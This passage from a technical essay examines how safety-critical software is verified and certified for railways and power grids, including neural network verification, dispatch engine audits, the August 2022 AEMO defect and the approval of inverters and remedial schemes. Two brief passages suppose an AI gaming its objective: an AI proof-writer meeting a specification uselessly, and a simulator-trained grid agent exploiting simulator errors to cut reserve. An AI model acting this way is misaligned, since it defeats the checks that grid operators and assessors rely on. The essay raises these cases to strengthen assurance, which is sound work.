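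Verification tools themselves have known bugs, as Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies*. They propose that a fast, complicated tool should output, with each result, a certificate that a much simpler program can check. Engineers could then prove the simple checker correct and would not have to trust the complicated tool.

### Bounding a neural network

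A frozen neural network is also a mathematical function, so people can prove properties of it. In a common type, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. An exact analysis has to consider both cases for every neuron whose sum could have either sign, and the number of combinations can double with each such neuron. Bound propagation avoids checking these combinations by calculating limits that the outputs cannot exceed.

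Take an input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons,

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x)

and let the output be h₁ + h₂. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output cannot exceed 2. That is true but too pessimistic, because the two neurons are never both at 1. A better method bounds each neuron by a straight line in x:

h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the lines are added, x cancels and the output is at most 1, which is the exact answer.

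In larger networks, the limit computed from the lines is usually looser than the true one. If it is too loose for the proof, the verifier splits the range of inputs and tries again on each part, where the lines fit more closely. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a tool that can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics chip. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this tool came first in this year's competition for such verifiers.

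Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, applied it to power grids. They trained networks with three hidden layers to imitate the calculation that finds the cheapest safe generator settings for a given demand. Demand at each point ranged from 60 to 100 percent of its nominal value. For some networks, they also ran bound propagation during training and penalised large worst-case violations. For the networks that predict generator settings directly, the table shows how far those settings might exceed the generators' power limits, in multiples of a reference power, commonly 100 megawatts.

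| Connection points in the grid | Neurons per layer | Worst violation in 5,000 tests | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57 | 75 | 0.00 | 2.37 | 1.31 |
| 118 | 75 | 0.00 | 6.06 | 1.14 |
| 300 | 100 | 0.00 | 29.73 | 16.50 |
| 793 | 100 | 0.00 | 38.86 | 4.11 |

The tests found no violations, but the proofs could not rule out large ones, so the true worst case lies somewhere in between. Giraud and colleagues stopped each search after 100 or 300 seconds, so some of the gap reflects loose limits rather than actual violations by the network. They write that they verified every constraint, meaning that they calculated an upper limit on how far each one could be violated, and most of these limits were above zero.

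A line of ordinary code can enforce generator limits by capping any setting that is too high, but voltages and line flows follow from physics and can't be capped this way. Giraud and colleagues bounded these using networks with up to 250 neurons per layer that predict the voltage everywhere on the grid. On the largest grid, the penalty reduced the proven upper bound on voltage violations from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times. This is still large, because transmission grids normally stay within about 5 or 10 percent of nominal. The penalty also lowered the average match between predicted and actual demand at individual points on that grid from 89.5 to 84.9 percent. The smallest grid was the only one where they proved that no line would overload.

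A verifier may also fail to reach an answer. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) applies the same tool to a network that assesses whether a grid will stay stable after a disturbance. The procedure returns "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown", and a control room would need a plan for handling "unknown" results.

Even a successful proof usually applies to an idealised network, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while real computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues had to tighten the competition's rules this year because a result very close to a limit can change depending on which software runs the network. They still call neural network verification an open problem.

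### When nobody can write the specification

For a grid, the properties to prove already exist as limits on voltage, current and power. With better algorithms and more computing time, the ceilings should fall. For a camera that looks for obstacles, the desired property is that the network reports a person whenever one is on the track. To prove this, someone would have to define mathematically which of all possible images show a person on the track, including people who are crouching, half hidden or carrying a ladder. Developers train a network for this task largely because that definition is so hard to write.

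Researchers often prove local robustness instead. They take one image and show that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This is useful against some kinds of interference, but it does not show that the answer was right, and faster verifiers would not change that. If the network missed a person in the original image, the proof guarantees that it also misses the person in every copy altered within that limit.

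Sometimes engineers can make a specification possible by changing the sensors. RATP's first idea for the line 13 platform doors was to use two independent image-recognition programs. ClearSy judged this too risky for a project with ten months until installation, and used infrared, radar and laser sensors instead. It could then describe an arriving train as a sequence of sensor signals and write the logic in B. This worked for trains stopping at a known place, but it would be much harder to describe the objects that might appear on an open line in the same way.

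If a learned agent only requests routes, the interlocking's proof also covers those requests, so preventing conflicting routes requires no proof about the agent.

### AI as the author of the program

Another approach is to use AI before the system is approved. An AI writes an ordinary program together with a proof, a separate checker confirms the proof, and the railway installs the program. Assessors can read the code and trace it to requirements, so it matters much less that they cannot read the model that wrote it.

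AI can already write proofs about serious software. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude prove that one stage of an existing compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The proof was thousands of lines long and took about 96 hours. Experts had needed several months for a similar proof, which Claude used as a template. People guided Claude and reviewed its work but wrote none of the proof. Related work covers fixing real software issues with machine-checked proofs (*SWE-Proof*, 2026) and writing formal specifications (*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, 2026).

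A compiler has an unusually clear specification, since the translated program must do what the original did. Railway requirements are less clear, as the 400 criticisms on line 14 show. If proofs become easy to produce, most of the remaining human work will be deciding what to prove.

In an early example of this work, Lecomte and Germain's project at ClearSy used Claude to draft rules for checking ETCS data. A solver applied the rules, and engineers reviewed them. In a trial on data with deliberate errors, 42 rules produced seven alarms, each matching a planted error. Seven other rules had nothing to check, and the solver reported this separately so that nobody would mistake it for a pass. Claude also produced plausible rules that were wrong, for example by confusing two ways of measuring position along the track. The solver can catch a rule that makes no formal sense, but reviewers have to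 catch a rule that is too lenient and would pass bad data. ClearSy has not yet published how many drafts the reviewers rejected. The only rejection the paper describes in detail was of a simulator file without the required checksums, which gives little evidence of how well the process catches dangerous mistakes.

An AI author could also satisfy a specification in a useless way. An interlocking that keeps both signals red forever meets the toy junction's invariant, and the proof is very short. RATP's validators on line 14 guarded against this by specifying what the system had to do as well as what it must never do. Someone who understands the railway would have to write the same kind of specification for an AI, and check that it is complete, before a proof could provide much assurance.

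## How electricity dispatch software is certified

A dispatch engine's task is a single optimisation problem, whereas engineers have to piece together a railway interlocking's specification from many separate requirements. An outside expert can therefore compare the written dispatch problem with the market rules, and then the program with the written problem. Australia's main market bases its certification on these two comparisons.

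### The dispatch calculation

For each five-minute interval, the engine chooses the output gᵢ of every generator to minimise

total cost = Σ cᵢ gᵢ

where cᵢ is the price per megawatt-hour that generator i has offered. Supply must equal demand, and no line may carry more than its limit. Enough generators must also stand ready to change their output quickly if a power station or a large customer suddenly disconnects. Engineers call this readiness reserve.

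Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts (MW). Generator A offers power at $20, but it is at the far end of a line that can carry only 100 MW. Generator B is in the town and charges $50. The cheapest plan takes 100 MW from A and 50 MW from B, which costs

100 × $20 + 50 × $50 = $4,500 an hour

If the line had no limit and A were large enough, A could supply the whole town for $3,000. As it is, if the town needed one more megawatt, it would have to come from B, so the price there is $50.

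A short calculation proves that no cheaper plan exists. If A supplies a megawatts and B supplies the rest, the hourly cost is

20a + 50 × (150 − a) = 7,500 − 30a

Since a is at most 100, the cost is at least $4,500. A real engine handles hundreds of generators and constraints, but its solver can supply the same kind of proof for most of the problem. Anyone can then check the answer without knowing how the solver found it.

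Suppose B can produce up to 120 MW and the town needs 60 MW of reserve, which only B can provide. B generates 50 MW and keeps 60 MW ready, so the plan still works. If a mistake raises the reserve requirement to 600 MW, no plan can meet it. The engine still has to produce an answer, so it breaks a constraint and adds a penalty to the cost for each missing megawatt. These penalties, which nobody pays, determine which constraints the engine breaks first.

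With sensible penalties, B keeps supplying the town and holds its remaining 70 MW as reserve, which leaves a reserve shortfall of 530 MW. But if the penalty were $12,000 for each megawatt of missing reserve and only $10,000 for each megawatt of unserved demand, the engine would cut off 50 MW of customers so that B could hold more reserve. The two badly chosen penalties would cause this power cut even though the equations had not changed.

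### Two certificates

AEMO's *Scheduling Error Report* (2022) describes how an external provider certifies changes to the dispatch engine of Australia's national electricity market, which covers the eastern and southern states. The provider issues one certificate for the mathematical formulation, which it checks against the market rules, and another for the software, which it checks against the formulation.

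The two checks catch different mistakes. If someone left the line limit out of the formulation for the town, the program could solve that formulation correctly, and only comparing the formulation with the rules would reveal the omission. If the formulation had the right limit but the program read 100 as 1,000, only testing the software would reveal the error.

Some mistakes can get past both. AEMO also runs Western Australia's separate grid and market, whose published formulation includes the penalty values. AEMO's *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm* lists three emergency changes to these values in five weeks. On 30 October 2025, AEMO raised several penalties so that the engine would stop breaking certain safety limits. On 5 November it changed others because the engine was switching off generators that should have stayed on at their minimum output. On 4 December it reversed four of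 the October changes and adjusted two penalties again, to deal with the same problem when a single incident could disconnect several facilities.

In each case AEMO changed the numbers in the formulation, so the code may have been solving the published problem correctly. Market rules seldom specify how large the penalty for one kind of shortage should be relative to another. The certifier can confirm that the values match the document, but learning how they interact takes experience or many test cases.

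AEMO had made an earlier emergency change, in October 2023, to the steps before the optimisation. The original rule did not allow for measurement error, so a small error could make a generator near the edge of its permitted range appear to be outside it. The engine then dropped the generator from reserve duty and sometimes from producing energy. AEMO added a tolerance to the rule.

### How other markets check their software

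Western Australia's market rules require an independent auditor to certify every version of the software that sets prices and payments. In *Independent Assurance Report*, Paul, Robinson and Zukerman (2016) describe how their firm, PA Consulting, did this. For some tests, the auditors built their own model of a case, which could include a separate optimisation, and compared its results with the market software's. For others, they changed an input and checked that the right constraints took effect and that the program still made the best trade-offs. The auditors specified the tests, AEMO's staff ran them on the market systems, and the auditors reviewed the results.

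The operator must also keep each version working for at least a year after it last produces results, so that someone can reproduce them. Paul and colleagues watched AEMO rerun the old version for the November 2015 payments, and it gave exactly the same results.

Certificates apply to specific versions. PA Consulting Group's *Certification of WEMS software version 3.1.42* (2012), for example, is dated 30 June, the day before new markets opened in Western Australia. But under the rules, a change counts as a new version only if it could materially affect prices or quantities. In the year to June 2016, the operator installed 11 releases and the auditors certified two, including a rewrite of core calculations that was not supposed to change any result. The other nine kept their certification without further testing.

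When the auditors did test a change, they tested the new calculations and any others it had probably affected. They had last tested the whole of the main market system in 2007–08, though they tested its new components thoroughly in 2012. Each later certificate therefore relied on a chain of earlier ones. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that this approach saves money but becomes less meaningful over time or after major changes. They found that AEMO did not usually run its full set of manual tests on the exact version it released. They also found that three releases that year had introduced minor bugs or unexpected changes to procedures.

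A separate yearly audit now covers mostly paperwork. In the Economic Regulation Authority's *Report to the Minister for Energy* (2026), the auditor, PwC, explains that it checked AEMO's controls for obtaining certificates from third parties. It did not repeat or validate the dispatch engine's calculations, and it accepts no responsibility for the certifiers' work. The regulator's report summarises PwC's findings, so if the certifier misses a mistake, neither the audit nor the report is likely to find it.

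PwC found one gap in the public information about the engine's behaviour. AEMO must report each quarter which constraints the engine relaxed to reach a solution. The public report covered only 4 of the 42 types of relaxed constraint, because AEMO had limited its records to save storage space. The missing data would have helped outsiders spot badly chosen penalties.

New Zealand's rules focus more on the results that the system operator must achieve. The Electricity Authority's *Electricity Industry Participation Code 2010* (2010) requires the operator to keep the frequency at or above 48 hertz after an ordinary sudden loss, and to give the dispatch tool the information it needs to schedule enough reserve. The regulator reviews the operator's performance and publishes its findings. Another part of the code requires independent software audits. The regulator also publishes vSPD, a separate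 implementation of the dispatch calculation, which people outside the operator and its certifier can run on past cases to look for discrepancies.

ISO New England, which runs the grid and market in six US states, uses an outside certifier, according to its annual market reports. The certifier tests the mathematical formulation behind each part of the market software and issues a separate certificate for each. It repeats the tests every two years, or sooner after a major change, so the certificates do not depend on an ever longer chain of old tests. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, went further when it replaced its whole market design in 2010. Before the official start, it ran months of trials with offers from real generators, and in some of these trials the new software controlled the grid for several hours.

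### A regulator gives up its veto

From the start of Australia's national electricity market, a rule barred the operator from changing market software without permission. AEMC's *National Electricity Amendment (AER Authorisation of Software Changes by AEMO) Rule 2014* (2014), a draft decision by the commission that makes the market's rules, explains that this rule had little effect in practice. From 1999, the body in charge treated a change as approved if the operator had followed its own change procedure and fewer than six market participants objected. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) kept this approach when it took over in 2005. In 14 years, the operator never had to ask for specific permission to make a change that a participant opposed.

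In July 2012 the AER asked to be relieved of the duty because reviewing each change would add very little value. It suggested a new rule requiring AEMO to follow its own change manual. AEMC planned to fast-track the request as uncontroversial, but a power company and two industry associations objected, so it held a full consultation.

In its draft decision of January 2014, AEMC agreed that the AER should give up the duty, partly because the AER lacked the expertise to judge software changes. But AEMC refused to make the manual binding, because it would then have to specify the manual's contents and the AER would have to enforce them. The industry committee that was supposed to meet every year to update the manual had not met for four years.

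AEMC's *Publication of final rule determination and final rule* confirmed both parts of the decision on 17 April 2014. AEMO still has to document how dispatch works, including the software and algorithms. It must appoint an auditor at least once a year to review how it manages software, and it reports to the AER on the changes it has made. The audits and reports mostly come after a change, so the external certifier became the main outside party examining a new version before it goes live.

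The decision probably removed little protection, because nobody at the AER had been examining the changes. It could instead have given the AER the staff to examine them, but AEMC did not consider that option in its draft. AEMC regarded the operator as responsible for its own tools and the regulator as responsible for checking that the operator obeyed the rules.

### 10 August 2022

The worst failure of the certification process began with an update that AEMO wrote to prevent very long solution times. In early 2022, the engine had failed to solve a case in an offline study of congestion costs for the AER, and AEMO concluded that the same thing could happen in live dispatch. The update was not supposed to affect any input, calculation or output, so AEMO classed it as "non-functional". The formulation had not changed, and the certifier checked only the software.

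Many constraints in the engine share terms, such as a count of the power stations running in a region. AEMO writes each shared term once, as a "generic equation", and gives it a default value in case data are missing. The update introduced a defect that affected constraints whose requirement contained several generic equations. The engine calculated only the first equation and used the default values for the rest.

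None of the certifier's test cases contained such a constraint, so the certifier could not have found the defect. AEMO had written the cases, and the certifier had agreed that they were suitable. AEMO's other tests focused on solution time. AEMO had also installed the update in March in its pre-production system, which simulates the live environment, but that trial focused on solution time too.

The missing formulation certificate made no difference here, because the formulation was right. The code no longer matched it, and software certification is meant to detect that kind of mismatch. A claim that an update changes no outputs is also unusually easy to test by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. The defect affected dispatch from the first interval after installation, so running this test on a few recent cases would very probably have exposed it.

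AEMO installed the update at 11:30. One of the affected constraints sets the reserve needed in case a production line at the Boyne Island aluminium smelter suddenly stops using power. In simplified form, it is

requirement = largest production line's load + mainland load relief + 4 × Tasmanian load relief

Load relief is the change in other customers' consumption as the frequency moves. The Tasmanian load relief term is normally close to zero, but its default value was 1,100. Multiplied by four, the default added 4,400 MW to the requirement, which rose above 4,500 MW.

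The same thing happened to other reserve constraints. The engine scheduled almost five times the normal amount of four types of reserve, and still fell short of the false requirements. The prices of all four reached the cap of $15,500 per megawatt-hour in every region, and so did the price of electricity in Tasmania.

In far north Queensland, some constraints limit wind and solar output according to how many conventional generators are running in the state. The defect replaced most of that count with a default of zero, so the engine restricted output from wind and solar farms. Across the market, the error directly reduced wind and solar output by about 1,000 MW. Some producers then cut their output further because reserve prices were high, and hydro and gas plants replaced most of the lost output.

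AEMO found no threat to the security of the grid, perhaps partly because the defaults it describes erred on the side of caution, requiring too much reserve or assuming too few generators. If a default had set the reserve requirement too low, the grid could have run short of reserve without an extreme price to alert staff. The same programming mistake might then have gone unnoticed for weeks, until a large power station failed.

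Even with prices at the cap, staff took about 40 minutes to identify the software as the probable cause. AEMO had not told most of them about the update, because it did not widely announce non-functional changes. After AEMO restored the old version, dispatch returned to normal from the interval ending at 12:40. The error had affected 13 intervals. AEMO first told the market at 13:11, a delay it later called unacceptable.

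Two automatic safeguards did not help much. When the engine has to break constraints, it runs again with those constraints relaxed to find a valid price. The rerun appeared to succeed in seven of the 13 intervals, but it used the same faulty program. The second safeguard checks for incorrect inputs, but it reacts only if a region's electricity price and the flow between regions both change sharply, so high reserve prices could not trigger it. AEMO had already started considering a trigger for reserve prices after an unrelated error in Tasmania in April.

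AEMO estimated that the extra reserve and energy would have cost about $200 million. It avoided most of that cost by recalculating prices with the old version of the engine. It revised prices for the six unresolved intervals that day and for the other seven the next day, although the rules did not provide for the later revisions. Generators that had received instructions to produce too little could still claim compensation from a fund of just over $5 million.

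Afterwards, AEMO revised the defaults to reasonable worst-case values. It also recommended adding the affected types of constraint to the test cases and having key staff on standby during updates. The new cases should catch this defect if it returns. Comparing the test cases with every type of constraint in live use would also reveal any other types that nobody has tested.

### Certifying a learned dispatcher

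Suppose a grid operator replaced the solver with a neural network that reads the state of the grid and outputs a setting for each generator. People could still check its answers against the limits. For the town with two generators, three possible answers would compare like this:

| From A (MW) | From B (MW) | Cost per hour | Line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 51 | $4,530 | Below its limit |
| 100 | 50 | $4,500 | At its limit |
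| 101 | 49 | $4,470 | Overloaded by 1 MW |

An ordinary program can reject the third answer and show that the first costs $30 an hour more than necessary, even if nobody understands how the network produced them. The check has to be strict because the overloaded plan is the cheapest of the three, and a network trained mainly to reduce costs would learn to choose it.

But the checker needs correct limits. On 10 August, a checker that took its reserve requirements from the faulty engine would have found too little reserve and required more. It could have caught the error only by calculating the requirements independently, using the original measurements. The signallers' check on the Cambrian line failed because it was not independent in this way.

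An operator could also still test the network by replaying past cases. A year contains about 105,000 five-minute intervals, and the operator could run all of them through the network and compare its answers with the solver's. It could also reproduce old results, as Western Australia's rules require, if it kept the inputs and an unchanged copy of each version of the network, and controlled small differences in how computers round numbers.

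However, replay tests one decision at a time. If the network had set a generator's output differently at noon, the next decision would have started from a different state, and companies might have changed their offers. AEMO had this problem when it recalculated the 13 intervals, because the rerun could not undo the changes companies had made to their offers in response to the false prices. Testing a long sequence of the network's own decisions would require simulating both the grid and the market.

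The two certificates would still be possible only if the network had a written formulation to follow. An operator could train it to imitate the existing solver, as Giraud and colleagues did with their networks. The certifier could still compare the formulation with the rules, but could no longer show that the code implements each equation. It would instead have to measure how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, or prove an upper limit on the difference. A network trained by trial and error, or on the past decisions of human operators, might have no such formulation. The certifier could then compare only the network's behaviour with the market rules.

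Small updates would also be harder to certify if the software were a neural network. PA Consulting could test only the calculations that a change was likely to affect, because ordinary code has separate parts. Retraining a neural network can alter its answer to any input, so an operator could not safely call retraining a non-functional change and would need to repeat the full set of tests every time.

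An operator could avoid most of these problems by using the network only to suggest a starting point and letting an ordinary solver finish the calculation. The operator might gain less speed, but the existing certificates would still cover the final answer. The solver would also still produce prices, which a list of generator settings does not provide.

A written formulation also helps settle disputes. After the August 2022 error, AEMO could work out what instruction each generator should have received, because the old version of the engine gave a correct answer for each interval. The compensation rules depend on that answer. If a learned dispatcher with no formulation told a power station to produce less, the station's owner could complain that the decision was unfair or wasteful, but nobody could calculate what the instruction should have been.

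## Approving automatic emergency actions and inverter controls

Some overloads spread too fast for the dispatch engine or the control room to correct, so many grids rely on remedial action schemes, which respond automatically. Henneberg and Erwin counted 552 of these schemes in North America around 2016, just over half of them in the west (*NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*).

### One scheme, worked through

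*Making Full Use of Transmission Capacity* (Levitt, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple scheme. Three lines, each able to carry 500 MW, supply a large customer that uses 1,000 MW. Normally each line carries 333 MW, and if one fails, the other two carry 500 MW each. In maintenance season, crews take one line out of service. If a second line then fails, the last one has to carry 1,000 MW, twice its limit.

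The utility could build a fourth line. It could also make the customer halve its consumption throughout the weeks of maintenance. A scheme is cheaper than the line and less disruptive than the cut, because it disconnects 500 MW only if the second line actually fails. Its specification would look roughly like this:

| Part | In this scheme |
| --- | --- |
| Arming condition | One line is out for maintenance |
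| Trigger | A second line opens |
| Logic | If the scheme is armed and the trigger occurs, act |
| Action | Disconnect 500 MW of the customer's load |
| Limits | No more than 500 MW, and before relays open the last line |

For the rest of the year the scheme is disarmed, so the trigger has no effect. The designers also have to choose how the scheme detects an open line. It usually relies on contacts on the circuit breakers, and sometimes it also checks that the current has dropped almost to zero.

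California's grid operator has used automatic emergency schemes to connect 21,000 MW of renewables, but other operators are more cautious. The Southwest Power Pool, in the central United States, lets a long-term scheme cut at most 200 MW of load by default, and Texas accepts schemes only as a temporary fix. Both would probably reject this scheme as a permanent solution.

### Approval under PRC-012-2

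For years each North American region reviewed schemes in its own way. FERC's *Order No. 837* (2017), from the US federal energy regulator, approved a common standard, PRC-012-2, which has applied since January 2021. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) sets out the steps:

| Step | Who | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submit the design, studies and test procedure | Owner | Before the scheme enters service, changes function or retires |
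| Review the scheme | Reliability coordinator | Within four months, unless both sides agree otherwise |
| Evaluate it against the grid as it now is | Planning coordinator | At least every five years |
| Analyse each operation, and each failure to operate | Owner | Within 120 days, unless both sides agree otherwise |
| Submit a plan to correct any deficiency | Owner | Within six months |
| Test that it works | Owner | At least every six years, or twelve for "limited impact" schemes |

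The reliability coordinator oversees the grid across a wide area. NERC chose it to review schemes because it can see how they might interact and seldom has a stake in any of them. A scheme's owner must resolve every problem the coordinator raises before switching the scheme on.

Each scheme is evaluated every five years because the grid around it changes. If a town grows, a breaker that once cut off 200 MW may now cut off 300 MW. The functional test covers the equipment itself. Engineers feed in known signals and check that the right commands come out in time. They may test one segment at a time, and a correct operation in a real emergency counts as a test of the segments that took part. These intervals are long, and some regions already tested every year or two. According to Coyne (2026), in *Standards Update*, the first evaluations of existing schemes fell due only in January 2026, and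 the first tests of the higher-impact ones fall due in January 2027.

An owner can make some changes without another review by the coordinator, such as correcting an existing error in the logic or lowering the power flow at which the scheme arms from 500 to 450 MW. This saves a lot of paperwork, but changes that seem minor can lead to failures. The Australian dispatch failure of August 2022 began with a change that its makers had classed as non-functional.

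### Acting wrongly, or not at all

The most useful part of the standard asks what happens to the grid if the scheme misbehaves. For the customer with three lines, suppose a faulty breaker contact signals that a line has opened when it has not. The scheme disconnects 500 MW for no reason. The customer is furious, but each of the two working lines now carries only 250 MW. On the 50,000 MW grid used earlier to illustrate frequency, the surplus would make the frequency rise at first by

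60 × 500 / (2 × 4 × 50,000) = 0.075 hertz per second

which other power stations can correct by reducing their output.

If the scheme fails to act when the second line opens, the last line carries twice its limit until its relays disconnect it. If the lines supply only this customer, the damage probably ends there, and the coordinator could class the scheme as limited impact. This means that neither a false action nor a failure to act could contribute to a cascade or instability on the main grid. On a more tightly connected grid, the overload could spread.

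Schemes without that label must pass two harder tests. If one faulty component triggers the scheme by accident, the grid must remain stable, avoid a cascade, and keep equipment and voltages within their limits. If one component fails when the scheme is needed, the grid must still meet the rules' performance requirements for that emergency. A scheme meant for an extreme event does not need a backup, because the rules set no such requirements for those events.

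Designers can meet the second test by arming more load than they need. If the scheme trips three blocks of 250 MW, one breaker can stick and it will still remove 500 MW. Or they can install several controllers, which involves a trade-off. Suppose each controller fails to act with probability p and acts by mistake with probability q. If both are small and the faults are independent, the results are approximately:

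| Arrangement | Fails to act | Acts by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One controller | p | q |
| Two, either can act | p² | 2q |
| Two, both must agree | 2p | q² |
| Three, any two must agree | 3p² | 3q² |

If p and q are both one in a thousand, the last arrangement reduces each to about three in a million. But if all three controllers have the same mistake in their logic, they will produce the same wrong output, and voting will not correct it.

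The current standard covers accidental operation only when a single component malfunctions. An earlier version, which never became enforceable, covered accidental operation from any cause. NERC narrowed it so that owners would get credit for protections such as voting. The narrower wording is reasonable for a few lines of logic that a reviewer can read. But a learned agent could trip a power station by mistake with every component working correctly, so the earlier wording would suit learned agents better.

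A scheme can also work as designed and still make matters worse. On 8 September 2011, the loss of a 500-kilovolt line in Arizona overloaded smaller lines across the region. Ten minutes later, a scheme protecting one of them tripped 432 MW of generation that was helping to supply San Diego. The remaining lines from the north then had to carry more power to the city. Within 25 seconds, the current on those lines passed the 8,000-amp setting of another automatic scheme, which disconnected them, and San Diego blacked out. PRC-012-2 now requires reviewers to look for such interactions.

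Each added emergency scheme gives operators more to check. *Decision on ISO planning standards* (Billinton, 2023) reports that the logic of California's schemes had become complex enough to risk conflicting with the electricity market. The state grid operator's board approved simpler guidelines in February 2023. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, had gone further in 2015, recommending $275 million of transmission upgrades to avoid relying on a scheme from 1987.

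### Approving an inverter

Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current to match the grid's. Software in each inverter determines within thousandths of a second how it responds to a disturbance. Reliability coordinators don't review this software the way they review remedial action schemes.

Approval relies instead on device tests and simulation. A laboratory can apply a set of voltage dips and frequency changes to a sample inverter and check that it responds correctly. But a large plant may contain hundreds of inverters with settings chosen for the site, so testing one in a laboratory reveals little about how the whole plant will behave. The owner of a large plant therefore also gives the grid operator a mathematical model, which planners use to simulate short circuits nearby. If the plant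 stays connected in the simulation, the planners have no reason to object.

### Blue Cut and Odessa

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt line. Relays correctly disconnected the line, but solar plants that had no fault of their own also cut their output, by about 1,200 MW in total, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) lists 26 solar developments with inverters from ten manufacturers, so one bad product could not explain the loss.

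ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*, a post from an association of grid engineers, gives two causes for the loss. Some inverters stopped because they measured the frequency almost instantaneously and got a wrong value. Others were set to stop supplying current whenever the voltage left the range from 0.9 to 1.1 times normal.

The frequency error is easy to reproduce on paper. At 60 hertz, the voltage crosses zero every 8.33 milliseconds. A short circuit can shift the wave suddenly, and if that delays one crossing by half a millisecond, a device that times a single interval will calculate

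1 / (2 × 0.00883 s) ≈ 56.6 hertz

The actual frequency had barely moved, and measuring it over several cycles would have shown this. A real fall to 56.6 hertz would be a catastrophe, and disconnecting might then be the right response.

Planners' simulations could not have revealed this, because studies of large grids usually save computing time by representing the voltage by its size and angle and leaving out the shape of the wave. Such models cannot show an inverter responding wrongly to a distorted wave. The voltage setting was easier to simulate, but only if someone had entered the setting the plant actually used.

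NERC issued an alert to the industry. On 9 October 2017, another California wildfire, the Canyon 2 Fire, led to a loss of about 900 MW. Many inverters stopped when the voltage dipped, and some tripped on very brief spikes. Manufacturers had already fixed the false frequency readings that investigators found earlier, but investigators had not yet found these other faults.

The problem then appeared in Texas, where a short circuit on a transformer at a gas-fired plant near Odessa on 9 May 2021 led to the loss of more than 1,100 MW of solar output at sites up to 200 miles away (NERC, 2021). Many of the inverters had lost track of the grid's voltage wave or tripped on high voltage. In June 2022, Texas lost about 2,500 MW after a fault in the same area, including about 1,700 MW of solar. Southwest Utah lost several solar plants in April 2023. In each case the relays cleared the original fault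 normally, which is the situation planners simulate most often.

### Ten years to change the rules

In October 2023, the federal regulator ordered NERC to write standards for inverter-based plants by 4 November 2026 (FERC, 2023). The standards must cover data sharing, model validation, grid studies and performance during disturbances.

The central standard, PRC-029-1, took effect on 1 October 2026. An older standard regulated the settings of protection equipment, while the new one requires plants to stay connected and keep performing through defined disturbances. Coyne explains that owners must use simulations and settings to show that the design complies, then keep recordings from real disturbances to show that the plant complied in operation. A companion standard, PRC-030-1, requires owners to investigate unexpected changes in output.

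Many plants lack the recorders needed to make these recordings. Owners must have them at half of their older plants on the main grid by the end of 2028 and at the rest by January 2030. The operational half of PRC-029-1 will therefore not apply to some plants until more than thirteen years after Blue Cut. A standard on verifying plant models took effect in April 2026, but owners have until April 2029 to comply with most of it. Until then, planners will often have to trust models that nobody has compared with the plant's behaviour in a real fault.

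### An agent approved in a simulator

Developers will train a grid-control agent mostly in a simulator, because its mistakes on a real grid could cause blackouts. If assessors also test it in a simulator, the reliability of their approval depends on how closely the simulator matches the grid. The inverter cases show that a mismatch can last a long time, even when the equipment is common and the simulated event is routine.

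Training an agent in a simulator makes the problem worse, because training selects whatever scores well there, including actions that work only because the simulator is wrong. Errors in the planners' models only hid bad inverter settings, since engineers had chosen those settings without consulting the models. Suppose instead that an agent is trained in a simulator whose solar plants never drop out. If it is rewarded for low costs, it may learn to keep only 500 MW of fast reserve, and it will pass every test in that simulator. An event like Blue Cut would then leave the grid 700 MW short.

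Assessors can reduce this risk by using a simulator that a separate team has built and that models the wave itself where it matters. They can also replay recorded disturbances and check that the simulated plants lose as much output as the real ones did. Both steps might have missed the false frequency readings before August 2016, because engineers had no recording of such an event and did not know to model it. The two-part evidence in PRC-029-1 is therefore a sensible template for agents. Approval based on simulations would be provisional until field recordings agree with them. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Hu, Mulawarman et al., 2023) includes gradual introduction and redundancy among its criteria for accepting machine learning in this field.

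The question of what happens if the scheme acts wrongly also works well for learned agents, because reviewers can answer it from what the agent can switch, without knowing how it decides. If its wiring lets it disconnect one 500 MW block, planners can study the loss of that block at the worst possible moment. But the work grows quickly as the agent controls more switches. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations of positions and fifty have about a thousand trillion, even before considering the order of switching. A fixed cap on the total megawatts the agent can disconnect would help, but where the power is lost also matters. This study would also rely on a grid model, so planners would need a generous margin for the model's errors.

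Reviewers can also ask what happens if a learned agent fails to act. If the grid can survive without the agent, the failure does little harm. But if a utility is relying on the agent to handle emergencies instead of building a new line, it needs a backup, probably a conventional scheme.

A learned agent that watches hundreds of measurements and decides for itself when to act has no list of triggers to review. NERC defines a remedial action scheme as one that detects "predetermined" conditions, and much of the review depends on those conditions being specified in advance. The coordinator checks that each condition leads to the right action, and the functional test reproduces the conditions. Without them, "accidental operation" is also hard to define, because it means acting when the specified conditions are absent.

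Investigators would also learn less from the analysis after each operation. PRC-012-2 requires that analysis to establish whether the conditions were right to trigger the scheme, whether it responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it had any harmful side effects. With a learned agent, investigators would have no written design against which to answer the first two questions. They could answer the last two from measurements, although working out what would have happened without the agent takes another simulation.

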